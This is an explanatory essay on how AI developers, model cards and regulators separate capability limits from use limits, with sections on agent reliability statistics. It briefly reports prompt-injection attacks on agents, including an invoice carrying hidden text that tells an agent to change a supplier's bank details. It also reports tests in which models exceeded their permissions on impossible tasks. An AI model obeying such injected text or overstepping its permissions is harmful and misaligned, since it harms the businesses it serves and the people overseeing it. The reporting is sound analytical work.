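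Capability limits and use limits are different, even though the critics are right that nobody can call a system reliable enough without deciding how bad its mistakes are. The threshold formula shows the difference. The clinic that refuses a model with a 0.5% failure rate values a correct leaflet, so it would accept the model if p fell below 0.01%. Anthropic objected to mass domestic surveillance even when it works, so from its point of view B is negative and the average result is a loss even at p = 0.

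Anthropic's claim that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons is more like the clinic's. It implies that some failure rate would be low enough, but Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on p and still disagree about L. Officials who worry most about losing a ship will accept a higher failure rate than people who worry most about a mistaken attack on civilians. Reporting p would not settle that disagreement, but it could end the argument about how often the model fails.

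So developers can keep only the measurement part of a capability limit separate, along with the choices that went into it. Whether the model is reliable enough is part of the decision about a particular use. Aviation regulators made that decision for everybody when they chose a safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft structures. A single standard is easier to defend for a wing, which nearly everyone agrees should not break off, than for a model that translates both parcel notes and drug leaflets.

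### When a debate about ethics hides a failure to work

Asking about capability on its own is useful in practice, even if the separation is imperfect. Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that scholars and policy makers often discuss whether an AI system is fair, explainable or open to misuse without first asking whether it works. They chose 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, bad engineering, problems after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

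Raji and colleagues report, for example, that auditors of hiring software mainly check whether it selects applicants from protected groups at no less than 80% of the usual rate, and rarely check whether it can pick good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would usually pass such an audit if enough people applied, so passing doesn't show that the software is useful to the employer.

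Another of their cases involves immigration. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English test for a British visa. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, lacked the expertise to check the results but began cancelling visas anyway. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Applied to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, those rates would mean that between about 340 and 10,000 people were wrongly accused. People can disagree about whether a government should use voice recognition on foreign students, but the ministry needed to know the error rate either way.

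Some failures are more basic than a high error rate. Raji and colleagues discuss software that supposedly detects "criminality" in a person's face, though the only plausible link between the face and the label is bias in who gets called a criminal. A policy that bans such software because it is oppressive may leave readers thinking that it works.

Their cases predate the current generation of general-purpose models, and most involve narrow systems. They also chose cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases are poor evidence about how often AI fails today. The argument about the order of questions does not depend on the failure rate, though. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applied their classification to general-purpose AI and warned that some failures appear only in real use, so a model's test results may not reveal them.

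Raji and colleagues accept that people can dispute what counts as accurate, and they describe some engineering choices as normative, such as whether to catch more cheats or protect more innocent people. One of their examples shows how a developer can make such a choice without the customer noticing. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The testers used the default setting, which accepted matches at 80% confidence. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%. But that advice was buried in manuals, and at least one police customer said it had not known it needed to change the setting.

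### How European law treats the two limits

The European Union's AI Act puts the two kinds of limit in different articles. Article 5 bans some practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Articles 13 and 15 cover *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, asylum decisions and medical devices. Providers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with the system's known limitations. Like "reliable enough", "appropriate" doesn't specify how accurate a system must be, so somebody has to decide that for each kind of system.

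Even Article 5 mixes the two kinds of reason. It bans most software that infers people's emotions at work or school, and lawmakers cited both the employer's or school's power over the person and the poor reliability of such software. More reliable software would remove only the second reason. The article exempts medical and safety uses, where the possible benefit is larger.

Many of the Act's rules on accuracy do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added two bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these starting dates:

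| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| The two added bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Accuracy and instructions for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

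In early December 2026, the Act's use limits are in force, but Article 15 does not yet require a company selling hiring software in Europe to state the software's accuracy. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards, and by October they had published only one, on quality management. The bans may have come first partly because a government can ban a practice without agreeing on how to measure it.

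The Act's definition of *intended purpose* connects what a system can do reliably with what its provider permits. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider tests accuracy for that purpose, and the purpose largely determines whether the system counts as high-risk. A company that sells a chatbot for planning holidays has few duties under the Act, but it would have many more if it sold the same chatbot for judging asylum claims. The company's decision about permitted uses therefore determines which error rates it has to publish.

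*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that a provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must consider the risks of such misuse and warn about them. For example, if a provider of software for sorting job applications can foresee that managers will also use it to choose whom to dismiss, it cannot simply forbid that use.

Another provision has the opposite effect. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally help by supplying information and technical access. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's note on the 2026 changes, describes an exception for providers that have expressly prohibited such a change. The exception lets a provider avoid handing over information about capability by writing a use limit. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic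 gives American suppliers the opposite incentive.

The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army bought a model to rank targets, the Act would neither ban that use nor require a statement of the model's accuracy, so the army would have to write both the ban and the requirement into its own rules and contracts. The Act could still apply if a hospital used the same model.

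### The Model Documentation Form

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. It commits signatories to documenting their models, keeping the documents current and storing old versions for ten years. It exempts most free, open-source models unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

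The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. Its fields cover the model's name, release dates, architecture, size, and types of input and output, followed by its licence and means of distribution. Others cover the training process and data, computing power and energy use. Three fields concern use:

- *Acceptable use policy*: a link to the policy or a copy of it, or a statement that there is none.
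- *Intended uses*: either the uses the developer intends or the ones it restricts or prohibits, in about 200 words.
- *Type and nature of AI systems*: either the kinds of system into which customers can build the model or the kinds into which they should not, in up to 300 words.

The form has no field for error rates or known limitations. A developer could write "should not be integrated into autonomous systems" in the last of these fields and comply fully without giving a reason. A developer that lists translation and customer support as intended uses need not mention what it prohibits, although a reader could look for that in the policy.

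Companies that build products on the model can ask for any further information they need for a good understanding of its "capabilities and limitations", and under the code the developer must provide it, normally within 14 days. But a company may never ask about a weakness it doesn't suspect, such as one in legal translation, and members of the public have no right to request this information. Developers of models with systemic risk have further documentation duties under the code's chapter on safety and security.

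*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work differently. Its templates for complying with the Act have separate documents for the data, the model and the finished application. The team that trains the model records its test results, and the team that builds the application records the application's intended use and limitations, with references to the other documents. This is close to what Jeffrey recommended, since one team measures p and another decides what it is good enough for. However, the application team still puts intended use and limitations in the same document.

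## Do model cards and system cards keep the two limits apart?

Most model cards mix the two kinds of limit, and the original design allowed this. Mitchell and colleagues gave the card nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They put out-of-scope uses under intended use, which covers what the model "should and should not be used for", a phrase that fits both kinds of limit.

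The paper's two sample cards show how much a short reason helps. The card for the smile detector rules out detecting emotions because people labelled the pictures by how the faces looked, not by what anyone felt. That is a capability limit, and a developer with better labels could try to remove it. The card for the abusive comment detector includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation" but gives no reason. The detector may make too many mistakes to work alone, or its developers may think a person should decide whose comments to delete.

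The second card also covers two versions of the detector. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. The line on moderation applies to both, which suggests that those errors were not the only reason for it. But version 5 may still have been too unreliable to use on its own, and the card doesn't give an error rate at which automated moderation would become acceptable.

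### Three later cards

NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces Meta's card for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from April 2025. Under "Out-of-scope", Meta lists illegal use, use that its licence or acceptable use policy prohibits, and use in languages or capabilities "beyond those explicitly referenced as supported". The models support twelve languages, and Swahili is not one of them, so using them in Swahili is out of scope, as is using them to break trade law. However, a footnote allows developers to fine-tune the models (train them further) for other languages, such as Swahili, if they follow the licence and the policy.

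Some developers seem to have read the language entry as a ban. On its developer site, Meta answers a question about whether fine-tuning Llama for an unsupported language violates the acceptable use policy. Meta says it does not, as long as the use otherwise complies with the policy and the licence.

Another footnote in the Llama 4 card is very clear. Meta tested the model's understanding of images with up to five images at a time, and asks developers who want to use more to do additional testing. The figure records how far Meta has tested, like a demonstrated crosswind in a flight manual. Unfortunately, Meta attached the footnote to a list that begins with illegal use.

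BigScience (2022), the research collaboration that built the multilingual model BLOOM, came closer to separating the two limits. Its model card lists out-of-scope uses separately from misuse. The out-of-scope uses include work in medicine, law, politics and finance, scoring people for jobs or credit, and producing summaries that have to be reliable. BigScience explains that the model's output "appears factual but may not be correct". The misuse list includes spam, disinformation, harassment and surveillance without consent, which would be objectionable even if BLOOM did them perfectly. However, both lists share an introduction about what users "ought not do".

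Lawmakers' views about which uses matter most also helped to shape the out-of-scope list. BigScience's glossary explains "high-stakes settings" by pointing to the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which was then a proposal. The card contains little evidence about how well BLOOM performs. BigScience had removed many of the test results because they were wrong, and the remaining task results are for writing Python code, where BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems at the first attempt. The card includes summarisation among the intended uses but excludes uses that need reliable summaries, and it doesn't report how often BLOOM's summaries are wrong.

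meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is a card that Meta published in August 2026 for an agent model small enough to run on a home computer. Its out-of-scope entry lists illegal use, use prohibited by the Apache 2.0 licence, and audio, which the model does not support. The licence entry excludes very little, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use a model for. Meta also refers readers to a usage policy, so it may have the same problem as Alibaba has with Qwen.

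The "Limitations" section of the Muse Glimmer card includes an age restriction after its notes on errors, video and languages. Meta says the model is "not intended to be downloaded by or used by" anyone under 18, but companies may put it into products that minors may use if the companies assess and reduce the risks and obey the law. The card has no test results for younger users, so a reader cannot tell whether Meta found a problem or is protecting itself from liability.

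The table applies the first section's four questions to the entries in the three cards.

| Entry | What would lift it? | Who may lift it? | Does it lapse when the model improves? | What follows if someone crosses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal use (Llama 4, Muse Glimmer) | A change in the law | Lawmakers | No | Legal penalties |
| Uses banned by Meta's policy or licence (Llama 4) | A decision by Meta | Meta | No | Meta may end the licence |
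| Unsupported languages (Llama 4) | Good test results | Any developer who trains and tests the model | Yes | Answers of unknown quality |
| More than five images (Llama 4) | Tests with more images | Any developer | Yes | Answers of unknown quality |
| Medicine, law, finance and scoring people (BLOOM) | Test results, but perhaps only in part | Unclear | Perhaps | Harmful errors, and a breach if the licence covers the use |
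| Reliable summaries and factual content (BLOOM) | A low enough error rate | Anyone who can test it | Yes | False statements |
| Spam, harassment and other misuse (BLOOM) | A decision by BigScience | BigScience | No | A breach if the licence covers the use |
| Text without attribution to the model (BLOOM) | A decision by BigScience | BigScience | No | A breach of the licence |
| Uses banned by Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Nothing to lift, as the licence bans no purpose | Nobody | No | Nothing |
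| Audio (Muse Glimmer) | A version that handles audio | Meta, or a developer who adds it | Yes | The model cannot do the task |
| Users under 18 (Muse Glimmer) | A risk assessment, for products | The company that builds the product | Unclear | Unclear |

Most entries are easy to sort with these questions, which suggests that the developers could have sorted them too. The entry on medicine, law and finance is the hard one, because BigScience gave errors as the reason for it but set its scope by how high the stakes are.

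How BLOOM's model card treats the two limits matters because the model's licence draws on the card. According to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the prohibited uses in the card informed the restrictions in the licence, and BigScience cites the model cards as a source in the licence itself. A warning about errors could therefore become a legal condition. Suppose a hospital fine-tuned a model until it summarised medical records very accurately. A warning in the card would no longer apply to the new version, but a ban in the licence would still bind the hospital until the licensor changed it. Chae and colleagues list medical and legal uses among the restrictions in the licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence belongs to the same family.

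### Weaknesses outside the limitations section

A customer who reads only the limitations section of the Muse Glimmer card will miss the model's most important weaknesses. That section includes a warning that the model "may still make errors in multi-step reasoning". In a benchmark table much higher up the card, Meta reports a score of 23.5% on a set of banking tasks. Two rival models of similar size scored 15.1% and 16.7%, so Meta can fairly call the result strong for a small model, but a bank would notice that the agent failed about three tasks in four.

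The same table includes a test in which an attacker tries to take over the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in material it reads. The attack worked 28.4% of the time. Meta promotes the model mainly for its ability to act on its own, but does not list these attacks among its limitations. Elsewhere in the card, Meta advises developers to add safeguards, such as asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone.

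Meta treats compression in a similar way. It offers two compressed versions of the model that fit on ordinary hardware, and lists "minor quality differences in edge cases" under limitations. In another section, it reports that the larger version lost 0.2% and the smaller one 1.0%, on average, across 15 benchmarks. These figures are more useful than the warning because a customer can use them to decide whether a 1% loss matters, though an average could hide a large loss on one task.

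Benchmark tables help customers choose between models, but a limitations section should also help them decide whether to use any model at all. The 23.5% figure belongs in both places, and adding it to the limitations section would do Meta no harm beyond some embarrassment.

### What the surveys found

Three surveys suggest that these cards are better than average. *What's documented in AI?* examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face as of October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A software search for typical section headings and keywords found a training section in 74.3% of cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% of cards had a limitations section and 47% an evaluation section. Most developers therefore had not written down any capability limits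 that could be confused with their prohibitions.

The researchers then grouped the sentences in the limitations sections by theme. About 30% of the sections discussed weaknesses in the data, 27% discussed weaknesses in the model, and 12% contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". Among the hundred most downloaded models, about 35 of the 39 limitations sections (89%) contained disclaimers. A disclaimer like this may rest on a weakness, but it doesn't explain what would go wrong if the reader ignored it. Warnings against misuse and high-stakes use appeared in 8% of the sections on uses.

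They also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Compared with 92 similar models, downloads rose moderately over the next three weeks. The time it takes to write a card does not explain why so many developers skipped the job. Measuring an error rate takes longer, though, and a card cannot include results from tests that nobody has run. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

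*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares model cards with the requirements of ethical guidelines. It derives 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies and ten cards. It treats out-of-scope uses and limitations as one requirement, under transparency, and permissions and restrictions as another, under benefit to society. This separates weaknesses from formal rules but leaves "out-of-scope" ambiguous. One of the paper's examples of an inappropriate use is autonomous decision-making, which a developer might rule out because the model does it unreliably or because the developer forbids it regardless of reliability.

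Almost all of the ten cards described intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. The cards mostly covered restrictions by referring to the licence. Ten cards are too few to support percentages, and this selection probably makes developers' documentation look better than it usually is. Five cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and the other five belonged to models popular on Hugging Face in early 2025. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers see the card as a marketing tool, which would also explain why Meta compared its scores with those of rivals.

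The most recent survey, by Chae and colleagues, uses a list of 500 models drawn up on 11 January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had fields on safety. The sample contains only popular models, so comparing these figures with the 43% from 2022 exaggerates the progress.

The 75.2% also needs some caution because it seems to come from a keyword search. The search terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word beginning with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities" and "availability". A mention of a model's "multilingual capabilities" would therefore have counted in both categories. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 models. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many safety sections contain only broad disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or the conditions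 in which the model fails.

Chae and colleagues found usage policies for 106 models, or 21.2%. They did not count Qwen's 96 models because neither the cards nor the licences mention Alibaba's policy. Counting them would have raised the share to about 40%. Excluding them seems right for a survey of what users are told, since a developer who downloads Qwen and reads everything that comes with it will not find the policy.

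More popular models did not have fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety terms a card contained. The developer mattered a good deal, with many such terms in cards from Meta and Google and few in Qwen's. Customers evidently do not choose models by the quality of their cards, so competition alone is unlikely to improve the cards.

### Three layers for open-weight models

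Chae and colleagues want the card, the usage policy and the licence to work together as informational, normative and legal layers. A *safety card* would describe how the model behaves, so capability limits would go there. A standard usage policy would state the limits on use, and the licence would make the policy binding.

Chae and colleagues' template for the safety card begins by listing what the card leaves out, including expectations about users' behaviour and legal obligations. Developers are supposed to report observed results instead of general warnings. An example entry records that a model refused 95% of direct requests for harmful help, and the developer must add the size of the test, its date and whether people or another model judged the answers. For the legal layer, they rewrote the Apache 2.0 licence to make the usage policy an attachment.

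The template does not fully separate the two limits. Its first section has a box for "Discouraged or out-of-scope uses", which a developer could fill with the same mixture of the two that Meta used for Llama 4. A later section reduces this problem by having the developer state whether the policy's prohibitions match the risks in the card and whether the licence reflects the card's limitations. The developer must explain any mismatch. Readers could then easily spot a ban with no corresponding risk or a serious weakness that no rule addresses.

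Chae and colleagues consider several objections, including one from research on compulsory disclosure, which found that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and are expensive to produce. They reply that most readers of model cards are technical people who can use the information, and that voluntary cards may spare developers stricter regulation. They also accept that a template should not overwhelm anyone, but theirs runs to several pages and has dozens of boxes. It seems optimistic to expect developers to fill it in when so many have left a simple limitations section empty.

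Critics may also doubt that developers will report their own failures. Chae and colleagues answer that selective disclosure becomes harder when three documents have to be consistent. That helps against careless omissions, but the same company writes all three and can leave a weakness out of each. They also suggest outside audits, which are a better answer. They concede that enforcing licences across borders is difficult, and they would rely partly on websites such as Hugging Face to remove models linked to misuse.

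One of the better arguments for separate documents is that they address some researchers' fear that more rules will hold back open science. Describing a model takes a researcher little effort and restricts nobody, while bans can be confined to a few dangerous applications. If a card mixes descriptions with prohibitions, a researcher who wants to study how BLOOM handles medical questions has to work out whether "out of scope" means the study is forbidden.

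### System cards and usage policies

Companies that run their models on their own servers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, already describe what a model cannot do reliably in a system card and what they forbid in a usage policy. This avoids a list like the one for Llama 4, but the customer has to connect the two documents. Neither company's policy gives error rates with its rules on human review, so a reader cannot tell how often a reviewer should expect to find a mistake.

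Developers set different rules for professional advice. BigScience put medical and legal work out of scope because BLOOM's answers might be false. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine, law and finance. Anthropic allows such advice but requires a qualified person to review it.

Suppose a hospital's doctors want a model to suggest treatments. With BLOOM, they would need a trial to find out whether the warning about errors still held, and a lawyer to check BLOOM's licence. Meta's rule would not stop them from using Llama, since they are licensed to practise. With Claude, they would have to review every suggestion even after an excellent trial. In all three cases the hospital needs to know the model's error rate, which none of the rules gives.

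Developers also use the tests in these reports to learn whether a model is dangerous, so they measure skills they would prefer it to lack. A hospital may not share that purpose. The Muse Glimmer card reports that Meta tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry and its ability to correct laboratory procedures. Meta found the model about as capable as others of its size and weaker than Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to create new threats. For hacking and loss of control, Meta inferred the risk from the rating of a stronger model, Muse Spark.

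A capability limit here supports a decision to release the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, which could remove the limit, so Meta's finding about biology applies only to the version it released.

### The NIST draft

The draft standard by Amironesei and Dunietz would make some mixing of the two limits harder. NIST published it in July 2026, took comments until 16 September and plans to offer the final version to the committees that write international standards. Developers would follow it voluntarily. The draft has separate fields for limitations and restrictions, and a developer who claims to follow the standard must not put information in a field if it doesn't match the field's description. Meta could not claim to follow the standard for a card that listed its rule on under-18s as a technical limitation.

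The draft is stricter about use limits than about capability limits. Its default template for models requires a developer to give the licence terms if outsiders can get the model only under certain conditions. The template recommends, but does not require, that the developer describe limitations when it knows of a use that people are likely to try and for which the model is technically unsuited. It also only recommends reporting weaknesses found in tests. A developer could therefore leave out every known weakness and still claim to follow the standard, provided it filled in the required fields.

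According to the draft's foreword, "can" states what is technically possible and "may" gives permission. This rule would have helped with many of the entries above. Standards bodies use it for their own texts, so developers don't have to follow it in their cards, but they could easily adopt it. The developer of the translation model might write that the model can translate newspaper articles from L, with serious mistakes in 30% of sentences, and that customers may not use it to decide asylum claims.

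The convention takes some care to follow, and Amironesei and Dunietz break it in their own draft. In the template for datasets, they ask for any limitations on how the data "can be used, modified, or shared" under the licence, where their rule calls for "may". The template for models has "may" in the same place. Both entries use "limitations" to mean legal restrictions, although "Limitations" is also the name of the field for technical weaknesses.

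NIST's draft covers models and datasets but leaves complete AI systems for later, because NIST judged that developers have less mature ways of documenting them. A bank that connects Muse Glimmer to its customers' accounts is running such a system, and the system's error rate will depend on the tools, instructions and safeguards the bank adds. The draft also does not count filters that check a model's output as part of the model. To the extent that the safeguards distinguishing Anthropic's Fable 5 from Mythos 5 are separate filters, a document that followed the template could describe both products in the same words.

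## Can a general-purpose agent's reliable range be stated in advance?

A bank that connects an agent to its customers' accounts wants to know beforehand which jobs the agent will do reliably. Companies that build self-driving cars face a similar question before they put a car on the road, and they answer it with an *operational design domain*. SAE International, the engineering society whose terms the car industry uses, defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day.

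A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in any weather short of snow or heavy rain. There are only a few variables, and the car can measure most of them with a satellite receiver, a speedometer and a rain sensor. If the rain gets too heavy, the car can pull over and stop. It also has a single, fixed function, carrying people from one address to another.

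The variables also mostly run from easy to hard. A car that can handle 10 mm of rain an hour can almost certainly handle 5 mm, so engineers can test near the edge of the range and infer much about the middle. Aircraft speed limits depend on the same kind of inference.

An operational design domain describes conditions but not events, so on a dry afternoon a mattress can fall off a lorry in front of a car that is well inside its domain. It also need not include the reasons for its limits, so motorways may be missing either because the car merges badly or because the company has no permit to use them.

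### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have taken a similar approach to machine learning, in which engineers train software on data instead of writing out every rule. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist a person. Its examples include a visual guidance system for landings and software that detects damage in X-ray images or debris on runways. One main challenge it lists is ensuring that the data used to train and check a system are complete and representative.

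Engineers cannot judge this until someone writes down the conditions the data should represent. For the landing system, these might be the runway's markings, the angle of approach, the visibility and the position of the sun. The team might then discover that it had 40,000 pictures of approaches at noon and only 200 at dusk. It could collect more pictures at dusk or exclude dusk landings.

EASA also wants assurance that a system has no "unintended function". That makes sense for a landing aid, but people buy general-purpose agents because they can do jobs their developers never specified.

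The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing rules, which require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. One of its examples is ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions using risk models that engineers developed with machine learning. The system's job is still narrow, because it works mainly from the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend.

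The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays as its designer left it, from *learning* AI, which adapts while in use, and wants different methods for assuring each. Most commercial language models today are learned AI, since their parameters stay fixed between releases. But test results for agents still soon go out of date, because an agent that keeps notes on earlier jobs can change its behaviour without any change to the model, and developers now replace their models several times a year.

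The FAA leaves the ethical use of AI outside its roadmap, while EASA includes an ethics-based assessment in the same analysis as the safety assessment. The FAA's approach is closer to the separate records that some people want for AI models. But the FAA accepts that some questions of fairness are also questions of safety. For example, a device that monitors pilots' health must work for pilots of every ethnicity.

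### What an agent's envelope would have to cover

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. The agent opens emails, reads the attached invoices, compares them with orders and delivery notes, enters the amounts in the accounts and prepares payments. To state where this agent is reliable, somebody would have to specify at least five things:

- *Task type and length.* Copying a total from a page is a different job from working out why an invoice does not match the order. A batch of 500 invoices also gives the agent more chances to go wrong than a batch of five.
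- *Tools.* The company might switch to a new program for reading PDF files, and the new program might drop the minus signs from credit notes.
- *Permissions.* An agent that can only read the accounts cannot damage them, but one that can pay suppliers could empty them.
- *Surrounding software.* The software that connects the model to its tools determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see.
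- *Hostile input.* A criminal can send an invoice with hidden text that instructs the agent to change a supplier's bank details.

The kinds of document an agent handles do not vary along a single scale the way rainfall does. A credit note is not halfway between a parking receipt and a disputed bill, so success with two kinds of document is weak evidence about a third. A trivial difference can also cause more trouble than a large one. The agent might handle a forty-page invoice perfectly but pay a one-page invoice a month late because the supplier writes the month before the day.

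The five factors also affect one another. If each had ten possible settings, there would be 100,000 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 30 million tests. Engineers could skip most of these tests if they knew which factors interacted, but for agents they usually learn this after something has failed. Criminals make the gaps in testing more dangerous because they will search for a combination the developer missed, whereas rain is no more likely to fall in conditions that engineers forgot to test.

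Success at hard tasks also doesn't guarantee success at easy ones. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If he is right, the furniture maker could learn little from the model's results in mathematics about how reliably it would handle invoices.

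### From one step to a whole task

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability s, and that the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting all k steps right is then s multiplied by itself k times, or s^k. For a task of 100 steps:

| Success rate per step | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
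|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A success rate of 99% per step sounds excellent, but on these assumptions the agent would fail at nearly two tasks in three.

Real agents violate the assumption of independence in two ways. First, they can recover from many mistakes. If the accounting program rejects an entry because the figures do not add up, the agent can reread the invoice and may still complete the task. Second, some mistakes affect later steps. If the agent confuses two suppliers with similar names at the start, it may carry out the next 99 steps correctly but on the wrong account.

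An agent's success rate per step is a poor guide to how often it completes whole tasks. Suppose each task has 100 steps, and the agent's only mistake is to pick the wrong supplier in one task out of 100, which spoils every step of that task. It then succeeds at 99% of steps and 99% of tasks. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every task and never corrects it, it still succeeds at 99% of steps but completes no tasks. A developer who reports only that 99% of steps succeed could therefore be describing an agent that completes anywhere from 0% to 99% of its tasks.

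### How many clean tests are enough

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn). Statisticians customarily ask for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A hundred clean trials show that the rate is probably below 3%, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. One failure among those 30,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300. The tester would then need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

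To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent whose steps are independent must fail at fewer than about 1 step in 10,000. Showing that it does takes 30,000 steps without a failure. But 30,000 steps make up only 300 tasks, and completing 300 tasks without a failure is enough to show directly that fewer than 1% of tasks fail. Testing whole tasks therefore takes no more work than testing steps, and it does not require the steps to be independent.

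The tasks must still be independent. Suppose the furniture maker tests its agent on 30,000 invoices from 30 suppliers that each use one template. If the template determines whether the agent reads the date correctly, the company has in effect tested only 30 cases. For an invoice from a new supplier, the upper bound is then about 10%, not 0.01%.

Collecting enough test cases can also take too long. A company that receives 2,000 invoices a month needs 15 months to collect 30,000, and by then its supplier will have replaced the model. Evidence about the old version is still useful if the new one does at least as well on the same invoices, but a bound as strict as 1 in 10,000 has to be established again. Developers can generate 30,000 artificial invoices and test the model on them overnight, but these may lack the coffee stains and crossed-out totals that cause errors.

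The 3/n rule also helps with reading developers' announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. This is a large improvement, but what it shows about the true rate depends on the number of cases tested. With 50 cases, the true rate could still be about 6%, and with 1,000 it is probably below 0.3%. A customer would treat those two results very differently when deciding how much access to give the agent.

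### Success on the same task every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 10% chance of failing each attempt, whatever the task. The second always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If a tester runs each task eight times, the first agent will succeed all eight times on about 43% of the tasks, while the second will do so on 90%.

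It is much easier to write a capability limit for the second agent. Its owner can find the tasks it fails, such as credit notes in foreign currencies, and give them to a person. A list of exclusions wouldn't help with the first agent. Its owner would have to check everything or run each task several times and compare the answers.

Tests of repeated success show this difference. One of the first for agents was τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents served simulated customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models, solved fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt and had a less than 25% chance of solving a shop task eight times out of eight. Agents have since improved so much that these figures are only of historical interest. But companies that repeat the same job thousands of times still need a measure of repeated success, which most headline scores leave out.

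### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of how long a task an agent can complete. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each one's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which the model succeeds half the time, so an agent can have a two-hour horizon even if it finishes the work in five minutes.

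The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls with task length. At p = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than h. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*.

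Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8. With that value, the formula gives GPT-5 a 90% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. The half-minute estimate depends too heavily on the assumed shape of the curve to be used for planning. But it does show how much a long horizon can shrink when a customer needs 99% reliability, and even 99% is too low for paying invoices.

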